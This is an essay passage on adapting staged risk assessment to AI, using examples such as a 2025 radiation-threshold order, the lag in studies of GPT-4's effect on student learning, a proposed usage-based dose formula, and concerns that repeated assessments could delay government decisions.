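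Any summary of the risk would depend heavily on these assumptions, which gives interested parties a reason to choose ones that favour them. Bogen describes an executive order of May 2025 that directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk of cancer. The order called for threshold-based limits but cited no evidence for the change. It also aimed to expand nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres.

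The four stages are hard to apply to AI mainly because the product changes faster than researchers can study it. Bastani and colleagues ran their experiment in autumn 2023 with GPT-4. They released a preprint in 2024, but the journal version appeared in June 2025, about two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT.

Researchers could partly solve this by measuring the dose in terms of what a chatbot does instead of which model it uses:

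loss per student = hours of use × answers taken per hour × loss per answer

Usage records could provide the first two numbers within weeks of an update. Measuring the loss per answer would still take a long study, but the loss probably depends more on how students learn than on which model wrote the answer, so the estimate could remain useful for several generations of models. The panel is still necessary because the formula covers only behaviour that researchers already know is harmful, and a new model may harm students in some unexpected way.

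An assessment of gradual disempowerment would get stuck at hazard identification, because there is still no agreed measure of the harm.

Bogen also reports the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's objection that ever more precise risk assessment could become a permanent excuse for delay. AI companies could put off a government decision indefinitely by asking for a new assessment after every update. A fixed deadline would help by requiring the government to decide with whatever evidence it has by then.
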